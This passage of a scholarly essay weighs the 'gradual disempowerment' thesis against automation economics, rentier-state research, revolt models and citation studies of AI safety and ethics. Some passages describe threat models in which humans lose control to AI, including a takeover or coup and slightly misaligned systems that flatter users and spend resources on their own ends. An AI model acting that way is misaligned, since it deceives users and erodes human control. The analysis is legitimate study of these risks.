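| Machines take over 10 tasks | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Then 25 new tasks appear and people do them | 75 | 50 | 60% |
| Or 25 new tasks appear and machines do them | 50 | 75 | 40% |

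Workers' income can rise even while their share of the total falls. If automating the ten tasks raises the country's income from $1,000 to $1,300, workers get $650 instead of $600, but if income rises only to $1,100, they get $550. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks roughly offset the displacement of labour by automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987. After that, automation displaced labour faster and new tasks appeared more slowly.

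Gradual disempowerment would require something like the last row to happen repeatedly. An AI system that could do almost anything people do would take most of the new tasks too, and the labour share would fall towards zero. But the example assumes that spending stays equal across tasks. If people kept even a few essential tasks, the country might spend a growing share of its income on them as everything else became cheap, and wages could hold up well.

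Some economists object that people will always find work because of *comparative advantage*. Even someone who is worse at everything can usefully do what they are least bad at, which frees others for more valuable work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, accepts this in principle. But in an interview that the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published in January 2026, he argued that hiring people could be more trouble than it was worth. He pointed out that nobody wants to employ twelve-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour.

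Comparative advantage also guarantees only some wage, which may be too low to live on. If an AI system can do a day's office work for 10 cents, and companies can buy as much of it as they like at that price, no company will pay a person more than 10 cents a day for the same work.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to more than wages:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
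2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
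5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become permanently unable to command resources or change the outcome, and perhaps even unable to keep themselves alive.

The main idea is that much of people's influence is unplanned. A car company pays wages because it needs workers, and other companies compete to sell those workers food, homes and holidays. If AI systems built the cars, the workers would have less to spend and other companies would have less reason to please them. The paper makes a similar argument about governments that no longer depend on taxing their citizens' work.

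Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear with those people. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected violence and sex and did not last. But if AI systems also create ideas and pass them on, mostly to one another, an idea could spread widely even if it was terrible for people.

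Duvenaud cites clickbait as a case where rewards already harm people. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and producers know it is bad, but anyone who makes something more worthwhile loses views. Giving each producer an obedient AI system would not change this.

The fifth step is meant to answer an obvious objection, that people could use the state and public opinion to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on influencing policy and opinion, which will help them grow richer still.

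Duvenaud thinks all this could happen even if engineers solved the alignment problem and every AI system did what its operators wanted. People might see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as governments did before the First World War. And a government might not let citizens have AI systems that would help them organize an effective protest. He also told 80,000 Hours that in the most likely future, people gradually lose touch with the state and the army until a coup or some other sudden takeover finishes the process. According to a summary by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%.

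### What the paper cites

Kulveit and colleagues list about 70 references. They discuss economics, history and sociology under a separate heading, where they cite Allan Dafoe and the sociologist Anthony Giddens. They also cite MacInnes, Dafoe and a third author on how competition between states shapes how each state governs its own people. They do not cite Ricardo, Marx, Polanyi, Max Weber, Wiener, Winner or Acemoglu.

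The paper therefore draws on social science, but it leaves out most of the classic debate about automation. Some of these omissions matter more than others. Leaving out Ricardo does little harm, because Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who take his question further. Korinek and Stiglitz consider whether AI could compete with people for scarce resources and push wages below what people need to live on. They also stress that redistribution could, in principle, leave everyone better off.

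Leaving out Acemoglu and Restrepo is a more serious omission. From their model, readers could have learned exactly what has to go wrong, which is that new tasks stop restoring the demand for labor, and could have found a statistic to watch. Leaving out Polanyi may be the most serious omission, since he explained why societies had resisted this kind of development before.

The paper also misdescribes a source from within AI safety. It says Paul Christiano argued that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, but a LessWrong reader pointed out that his *What failure looks like* includes a sudden loss of control. A version of the paper titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) still appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference six months after the original.

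Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase "shifted burdens" to mean that as people lose influence over one system, they rely more on the others. If wages disappear, for instance, people look to the state for an income. The phrase sounds like an older idea, "shifting the burden", which is a well-known pattern in system dynamics, a method of modelling feedback that the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Peter Senge popularized the pattern in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). In it, a quick remedy relieves a symptom, so people neglect a more lasting cure and often lose the ability to carry it out. Someone might drink to relieve the stress of overwork, for example, and become less and less able to reduce the workload.

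The two ideas overlap only partly. Moving a burden from the labour market to the state doesn't by itself damage anyone's ability to earn a living. It would fit Senge's pattern if regular payments led people to give up training and unions, so that they could no longer go back to relying on wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite nothing from system dynamics for the phrase and may have arrived at it independently. Senge's older pattern would have given them a useful way to test whether any proposed remedy, including a basic income, makes a lasting cure harder.

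### Is it just capitalism?

Leggett's "Feeding the Beast" (2021), which Kulveit and colleagues do cite, argued that corporate capitalism may already be a superintelligence that threatens humanity. If so, AI only speeds up a process that began long ago.

The programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick makes a related case against the AI industry in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026). He has an interest in the matter, as co-counsel for plaintiffs in several lawsuits over AI. Butterick separates the risks of AI as a new technology, such as easier hacking, from its effects as a "capitalist instrument" that amplifies centuries-old trends. He credits both halves of the older debate. He cites Marx's *Capital* for the observation that workers needed time to learn to attack the way capitalists used machines instead of the machines themselves, and a 1980 essay by Winner for the example of the mechanical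 tomato harvester, which only large growers could afford. The harvester worked well, and as a result the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

Butterick also describes how economic dependence could become political. Suppose AI companies put people out of work and then supply them directly with cheap food, health care and transport. The First Amendment stops the American government from withholding unemployment cheques from people who criticize it, but a private company could cut off its critics.

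Duvenaud largely accepts that the forces are old. He told 80,000 Hours that his argument was in a sense "business as usual", since economic and geopolitical pressures already lead to results that nobody would endorse. On LessWrong, a reader complained that the paper overlooked the long transfer of power from people to bureaucracies and corporations, and so didn't explain why AI was different. Duvenaud replied that bureaucracies and corporations have always had to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run them, which gives those people some bargaining power, and that AI could remove that need.

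The tomato harvester supports Duvenaud's reply. It put thousands of farm workers out of work, but other employers still needed workers, and the growers still needed customers with wages to spend. Butterick makes much the same point about whether mass unemployment would set off a successful workers' movement. He argues that past movements succeeded while industry and workers still depended on each other.

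Another problem with calling the mechanism capitalism is that ending capitalism might not stop it. Public ownership might well prevent a few shareholders from collecting all the income. But a socialist state that feared its neighbours would have the same military reasons to replace slow human officials and soldiers, and its leaders would then have just as little need of the population. Capitalism explains much of the pressure to automate, but not why people would be unable to recover their influence.

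Parts of the argument are older than the paper. Ricardo had already imagined machines that do all the work, though only in a letter, and Wiener had imagined people competing with them. Marx and Polanyi both analysed the economy, politics and culture together. The idea was not new within AI safety either. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the paper after trying to say a version of it "for a while now, with little success".

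Kulveit and colleagues' strongest claim to novelty is their argument that people's influence in every area has depended on the usefulness of human work and thought, so people could lose it everywhere at about the same time. In Marx's and Polanyi's accounts, people who were weak in one area could make up for it in another. Marx expected workers who lost out in the economy to take over the state, and Polanyi described voters and unions restraining the market. The argument about culture also adds something, because earlier writers on automation had little reason to consider ideas that could survive without people to hold them.

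### Would people put up with it?

The most detailed sociological criticism came in August 2026 from Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines the paper alongside Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms and concludes that both use social science "only superficially". Jedlička's two main charges are that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and that they include very little about conflict or organized resistance. Jedlička criticizes how the theory is used but doesn't accuse anyone of taking ideas without credit.

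The charge about feedback is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider a response that would slow the process down. They discuss using the state and public opinion to protect human jobs, then argue, perhaps wrongly, that companies would overcome this response.

Jedlička's criticism is stronger on conflict. The paper mentions strikes, uprisings and revolution, but mostly as powers that people have now and would lose, and rarely as things they might do while losing power. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper touches on revolution, but objects that it assumes AI-assisted security forces would prevent one from succeeding.

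Duvenaud has since said much more about conflict. In Wiblin's highlights, he predicts that many unemployed people would become full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay their group more would be the only way left to get ahead. He thinks a state that allowed today's level of civil disobedience would collapse if 30% or 40% of the population had that much free time, so governments would crack down. He and Jedlička both expect serious unrest, but they disagree about whether it would save people's influence or give governments a reason to remove it.

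Jedlička's historical evidence is the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but could have made a stronger claim, since Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in their history *Captain Swing* (1969), which the article cites, that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

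But landowners in the 1830s still needed labourers for the rest of the harvest, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of need to disappear. The precedents are most relevant to the years before replacement is complete. Jedlička's idea of a "social singularity" suits that period. It is the point at which people's expectation of powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI itself. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023, before AI had replaced them, and demanded rules on its use. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing than farm labourers were. If people act on a warning early enough, they can prevent what it predicts.

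That is close to Polanyi's double movement. Polanyi is the theorist who would help the article most, but Jedlička doesn't mention him either. The article does cite Marx, Weber and Winner's 1977 book, so it covers more of the older debate than Kulveit and colleagues do.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, for example, has stronger protection for workers than the United States and might absorb the shock better. Duvenaud would answer that countries which keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. The strength of this answer depends on how far behind they would fall, which neither paper estimates. Rich countries banned child labour and stayed rich. If keeping people in important roles cost a country 2% of its income, many voters would accept the loss, but few governments could accept an army half as strong as a hostile neighbour's.

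### What owners would keep

Another objection is that most people would lose their power, but not everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, points out that somebody will own the AI systems. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, those wages may fall to the cost of running the machines, because machines are so cheap to copy, and governments can tax whatever is left.

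A hypothetical country of 100 people has an income of $1,000. Wages make up $600 of it, or $6 per person, and ten people who own capital share the other $400. AI then replaces all the workers and raises the country's income to $10,000. Humans as a group are now ten times richer, but the ten owners receive $1,000 each and the other ninety people receive nothing.

On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of power. According to the notes, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would probably not compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen. They should also be able to cooperate, because the group is small and its members deal with one another repeatedly. The notes include a guess that, if AI systems really did what people wanted, the disempowerment of everyone would be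 about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

When Wiblin asked a similar question, Duvenaud gave the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet a huge new source of wealth grew up mostly without them. He added that English kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. He expects the human owners of a machine economy they don't understand to be in a similarly weak position, though he admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" about how they would lose their income.

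The aristocracy's history supports Duvenaud's fear about control better than his fear about income, because aristocrats lost political influence but often kept their property. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's very richest men were still landowners until about 1880, a century after industrialization began. The industrialists who overtook them were people who could own factories and sit in Parliament, whereas AI systems can't own anything unless someone lets them. Wiblin suggested that AI systems might eventually win legal rights, and Duvenaud agreed that it would be hard to deny property forever to the most productive beings in the economy.

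Weber's work would have helped Duvenaud here. Weber observed that a ruler surrounded by trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, because the officials know things the ruler can't check. The owners of an AI company would have the same problem with their AI systems as a king has with his officials. The problem is less serious if the systems are truthful, as the notes assume, and much more serious if they aren't.

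Duvenaud also described how owners could lose property without anyone breaking the law. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. If land or energy became scarce and machines could make far better use of an acre than a family could, similar taxes might push the family out too. He discussed the erosion of property rights again in *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, a December 2025 podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute.

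The notes describe one version of universal disempowerment that their author found more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. The systems flatter their users, who come to think it's harmless for AI to spend some resources on its own purposes. Careful people use AI less and so fall behind. The disempowerment comes mostly from cultural change and doesn't require an elite to plan it.

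It may matter little to the ninety people without capital whether ten owners or the machines are in control, but the remedies differ. If the owners remain in control, a 10% tax on the country's $10,000 would give all 100 people $10 each, more than the $6 they used to earn. The owners could easily afford the tax, but if they refused to pay it, the ninety would no longer have any work to withhold.

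## Rentier states and governments that depend less on citizens

Those ninety people might still get help from their government if it had a reason to help them. Political scientists have long argued that governments look after people partly because they need them. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly described how European rulers who wanted to fight wars had to get money and soldiers from their subjects, who won rights in return. Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that forcing every taxpayer to pay would cost a ruler too much, so most have to comply more or less willingly. They are more likely to do so if the ruler keeps promises and other people pay too.

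If Tilly and Levi are right, a government that could do without its people's money and soldiers would have less reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could put any government in that position. They credit the idea's sources, citing Tilly, Levi and the main book on *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxes from their citizens. But those three works date from 1990 or earlier, and political scientists have since debated for years whether oil has this effect.

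### States that live on oil

A rent, in this sense, is income far beyond the cost of producing something. Oil that costs $10 a barrel to pump and sells for $70 yields a rent of $60. In 1970 Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In *The Rentier State* (1987), edited with Giacomo Luciani, Hazem Beblawi added that the government receives the money directly and that only a few people help to produce it. A country that exports coffee would not normally qualify, because coffee takes many workers and private sellers usually receive the proceeds.

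Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, collected reasons why an oil-rich state might stay authoritarian. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in its spending. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, discourage independent groups from forming, and pay for more police and soldiers. A country can also get rich from oil without the spread of education and skilled work that has helped people elsewhere to organize.

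The argument about taxes is the closest to Tilly's. Ross reports that John Waterbury disputed it because he saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever made people demand that governments account for their spending. Waterbury argued that heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory to taxes, security forces and the law. Most governments now get much of their revenue by taxing people's work, which gives them a reason to invest in people. Suppose a year of schooling costs the state $10,000 and raises the taxes a pupil will later pay by $15,000. Even a government that cared only about revenue would pay for it. If AI were going to do the pupil's job, the government would lose the $10,000 it spent.

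A government also can't treat its security forces, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual soldiers can also refuse to shoot. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. People now use their judgement when they write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems did most of this work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to use against the state.

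A basic income funded by taxes on AI companies would replace people's wages but not their influence over the government, since they would rely on a government that no longer depended on them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases its whole argument on a comparison with oil. Its title adapts the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Political scientists also use the term for oil's effect on democracy. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries, but a state that lived on AI would not. Oil states also still need people in their armies and ministries, whereas AI could do those jobs.

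The comparison also has weak points. An oil field keeps much of its value if its owner does nothing, but an AI company has to keep investing to stay ahead of competitors, who may force its prices down until little rent is left. Beblawi's definition requires the rents to come from abroad, so it would exclude a government that taxed its own country's AI companies if their customers were mostly at home. An automated economy would meet his other condition, that few people produce the income, better than any oil state does.

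Drago and Laine quote at length from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and a small group around the president kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share their wealth when they fear a revolt. A government's source of income is therefore not enough to predict how it will treat its people.

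### Three studies of oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 with its fuel exports five years earlier, measured as a percentage of its economy. He controlled for income, religion, the country's previous score, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the year. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For Nigeria and Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45% of the economy, this means a score roughly 1.6 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect.

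But oil countries may differ from others in ways that nobody has measured. To address this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They used *country fixed effects*, which remove any lasting difference between countries, such as geography or colonial history. They found no sign that oil led to less democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they thought only eight might have suffered from a resource curse. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his own finding about oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

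Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied to Haber and Menaldo using the same data. About half of the earlier study had looked only at resource-rich countries. An oil country's democracy score might rise from 20 to 30 out of 100 while similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. Someone who looked only at the oil country would think that oil had done no harm, even though the country had fallen 30 points behind. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when both groups became more democratic but the oil producers changed much less.

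They also objected that most of those two centuries could provide no evidence about oil. No country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit in most oil-producing countries outside the West. Then governments took over the industry. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

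| Period | How often countries became democratic |
|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | Almost equally often with and without oil |
| After 1980 | More than twice as often without oil |
| After 1980, counting only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers | Five times as often without oil |

Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980 and found that it became negative, even with country fixed effects. The size of the effect depends heavily on the date they chose. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They also concede they can't prove that government takeovers of the oil industry caused the change.

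Their explanation fits the timing, and Haber and Menaldo's finding holds for the earlier years. Ross (2013) later reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, though he had taken part in the dispute himself.

### What the studies would have changed

Kulveit and colleagues cite none of the three studies, which would have narrowed their comparison with oil without refuting it. Andersen and Ross note that, according to other research, oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. The evidence therefore supports the fear that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power much more than the fear that it would make an established democracy undemocratic.

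Norway is the standard exception to the resource curse. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. Drago and Laine discuss Norway and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine's chapter on the curse doesn't cite Ross's 2001 paper or the two replies to it, but it does include the exception for fairly strong democracies, which Kulveit and colleagues leave out.

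Drago and Laine write that people will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments get their money the way Norway, Saudi Arabia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo do. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Norway would already look cursed by this test. A better warning sign would combine the source of a government's revenue with some measure of whether voters can still remove that government.

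A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. That is fair, and Masi and Ricciuti's comparison of many countries is better evidence. Norway is also less reassuring than it seems, because Norwegians still do their country's work, pay much of the other 70% of its revenue and serve in its army. Their experience shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not what would happen if the government needed nothing from its citizens.

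The history of oil also raises the question of who would receive the profits from AI. Companies kept much of the oil money before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a resource curse in that period. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would lose taxes on wages without gaining much to replace them. They would be short of money and might well come to depend on the companies. The comparison with modern oil states works best if states collect large taxes from AI, as Kulveit and colleagues assume they will.

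Readers who start from the writing on AI may never learn of this dispute. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) recommends *The Intelligence Curse* as a core text and includes several older studies of automation, but no study of rentier states. The work Kulveit and colleagues cite presents the theory as it stood in 1987, before anyone had tested it carefully with statistics.

### When a revolt pays

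Eibl and Hertog's explanation of Oman relies on the fear of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) built a theory around that fear in *A Theory of Political Transitions* to explain why rich elites in control ever gave poor people the vote. Kulveit and colleagues call revolution the people's last resort but don't cite this work.

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple version of the model. The elite receives a share *θ* of all income. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share *µ* of the economy, and the citizens divide what is left. Without a revolt they have 1 − *θ* of the original income, and after one they have 1 − *µ*. Revolting makes them better off when

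1 − µ > 1 − θ, which means θ > µ.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people with a total income of $1,000 a year, an elite of 20 receives $600 and the other 80 people get $5 each. Those 80 would gain from a revolt if it destroyed less than 60% of the economy. If it would destroy more, they accept their $5, and the elite does not need to offer them anything more.

Citizens can't threaten a revolt every year, because it is hard to organize one. The elite may promise to share its wealth, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to keep the promise. Suppose a threat arises in one year out of three on average, and people count each year 10% less than the one before. In a year of threat, this year then makes up 10% of what the citizens care about, and future years of threat make up a third of the other 90%. Together that is 40%. If everyone got an equal $10 in years of threat and the citizens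 went back to $5 in between, they would average

0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $5 = $7.

So if a revolt would leave the poor with more than $7 each, temporary generosity can't buy them off. The vote is worth more to them because they keep it after the threat of revolt has passed. If taxes waste nothing, a poor majority would vote for equal incomes of $10 every year.

| Share of the economy a revolt destroys | Citizens' income after a revolt | What the elite does if it can't use force |
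|---|---|---|
| 24% | $9.50 | Gives them the vote |
| 52% | $6.00 | Pays each of them $2.50 in years of threat |
| 80% | $2.50 | Nothing |

History offers some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Acemoglu mentions another explanation for why elites shared power, from Oded Galor and Omer Moav, who suggest that elites gained from extending the vote because it went along with investment in a better-educated workforce. AI could remove that motive too.

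### Revolt against machines

The elite can also use force. In the table's middle row, buying off the citizens costs the elite $200 in a year of threat. If repression would cost $250, because soldiers want more pay and strikes close the factories, the elite prefers to pay the citizens. If automated police and surveillance reduced the cost of repression to $50, the elite would repress them and keep $550 instead of $400.

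Automated security could also make a revolt hopeless. In the model, this is the same as a revolt that destroys everything, so *µ* is always 1. The elite's share can't be greater than 1, so citizens never gain by revolting, even if the elite takes $990 of the $1,000 and leaves them 12.5 cents each. Greater inequality normally makes a revolt more attractive, but here it makes no difference, and the elite would never need to offer payments or votes to keep the peace.

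Drago and Laine make a similar point about Oman. They doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government that could spot nearly every threat and had cheap, effective drones. They also warn that a ruler who has shared wealth under pressure can always go back to repression. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory describes the same problem of broken promises.

That theory also covers existing democracies, where the oil evidence helps least. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a democracy that redistributes income gives the rich a motive to overthrow it. A coup now needs willing soldiers, but automated forces might not have to be persuaded. The rich may not even need a coup, because another model in Acemoglu's slides shows that an elite can respond to democracy by spending more on informal influence such as lobbying. In the simplest version, the elite gets its way exactly as often as it did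 before people had the vote. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a similar country, where people still vote but little depends on the result. They could have explained it better with these models than with the comparison to oil.

Kulveit and colleagues add to both rentier-state theory and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Rentier-state theory is mainly about money, but an oil-rich ruler still needs people to carry out orders. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, yet he fell in 1979 when the army stopped defending his government. A ruler with automated forces might not face that danger, provided the machines obeyed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the threat of revolt comes and goes, so an elite has to expect its return. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why the threat might disappear for good, at the same time as the government stops needing people's taxes.

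These changes don't have to happen at once, and their order matters. If machines take over offices and factories first, the elite's share might rise to 90%, leaving the citizens $1.25 each. If the machines kept running and a revolt destroyed only 24% of the economy, the citizens could have $9.50 each by revolting, and the police and soldiers would still be people who might join them. The elite would then have good reason to offer the citizens a great deal, though Acemoglu also finds that the more the elite would lose from democracy, the more it will spend on repression instead. If governments automate their security forces before most people lose their jobs, the citizens may never get that chance to bargain.

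## Who works with and cites whom

The reference lists of a few prominent texts can't show how often AI safety researchers overlook other fields, because critics pick the texts that make their point. Several recent studies have looked at hundreds or thousands of papers instead. Most of them compare AI safety with *AI ethics*, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which has drawn more on the social sciences.

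### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped collaboration between the two fields. They presented the study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve computer science and AI ethics conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. These papers were written by 20,690 people.

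Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. They scored authors in the same way, pooling each author's papers. Among the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author ties joined people in the same field. If two groups of roughly equal size formed teams at random, the figure would be about half.

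The 83% figure calls for caution because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Suppose Ana has written only safety papers and Ben only ethics papers. If they write a safety paper together, it goes on Ben's record too, and he becomes a mixed author. By these definitions, a pure safety author can never have a tie to a pure ethics author, so the 17% of ties that cross the divide must involve mixed authors whom the study somehow assigned to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Because co-authors share at least one paper, they also tend to get similar labels, which raises the percentage of ties within each field. The randomized networks that Roytburg and Miller used for comparison don't correct for this. The two fields are probably separate, but less sharply than the 83% suggests.

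A few people connect them. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1% still carried 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the fact that some scientists have far more co-authors than others, and would appear however one divided them. (The abstract says that 5% of *papers* supply more than 85% of the connections, but the results give a figure of this size for authors.)

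Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship is a good measure of who works together, but it is little help in measuring credit. For example, researchers today can credit Elinor Ostrom by citing her, but they can't collaborate with her because she died in 2012.

### What the papers discuss

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied what safety research covers. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and followed up references from 11 influential papers. They screened almost 2,800 results and kept 383. The most common topic was noise and outliers, which includes problems such as wrongly labelled training examples. Only some of the papers dealt with existential risk.

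The review argues that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on safe technology, because both deal with reliability, control and protection from attack. This is a reasonable answer to people who think the field is only about extinction, but it doesn't answer the charge of rediscovery, because the review compares topics rather than reference lists. The review also acknowledges that it leaves out web forums, so it would have missed *Meditations on Moloch*, *What failure looks like* and much of the other writing on structural risk.

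In March 2026, the same two researchers published *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. This time they included unreviewed papers from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. In a later version of the study, a language model read each paper and scored how seriously the paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

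| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 60% | 75% |
| Reject the other field's approach outright | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Place the two fields' concerns side by side | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Engage closely and combine the two | 2.1% | 1.2% |

Safety researchers mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety, although most of these mentions are brief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged". They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't show whether an omission is deliberate. Someone who writes about making image recognition work in fog may have no reason to bring up discrimination.

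The scores are also rough. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure doesn't come from an independent check.

They warn that when researchers politely divide up the work and leave each other alone, one field may "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them, but they don't count how often this happens. Counting references to AI ethics would also be a poor substitute for counting references to social science. The 60% would include a safety paper that cited Perrow, Ostrom and Holmström but no ethics research, and would exclude one that mentioned a test for biased language.

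*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers far more papers but examines only their titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from their definitions, because they told the models that ethics research is about harm to people and groups, and that safety research is about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. The 11% figure is still informative about what safety researchers choose to put in an abstract, but it doesn't measure whom they cite.

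### What researchers say about working with people

None of these studies explains why the fields stay separate, but Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers themselves in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data directly from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork.

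Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups. They also saw less advantage in human research than "sociotechnical" researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Part of the reason was unfamiliarity. One technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. But people in every group valued human research more than they practised it, and they rated time and money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but had to drop it after losing a grant.

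Junior researchers also depend on supervisors who may not approve of social research. A doctoral student said their adviser only wanted to improve benchmark scores, so the student was fitting social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee, who wanted to be accepted as a theorist, feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as women's work.

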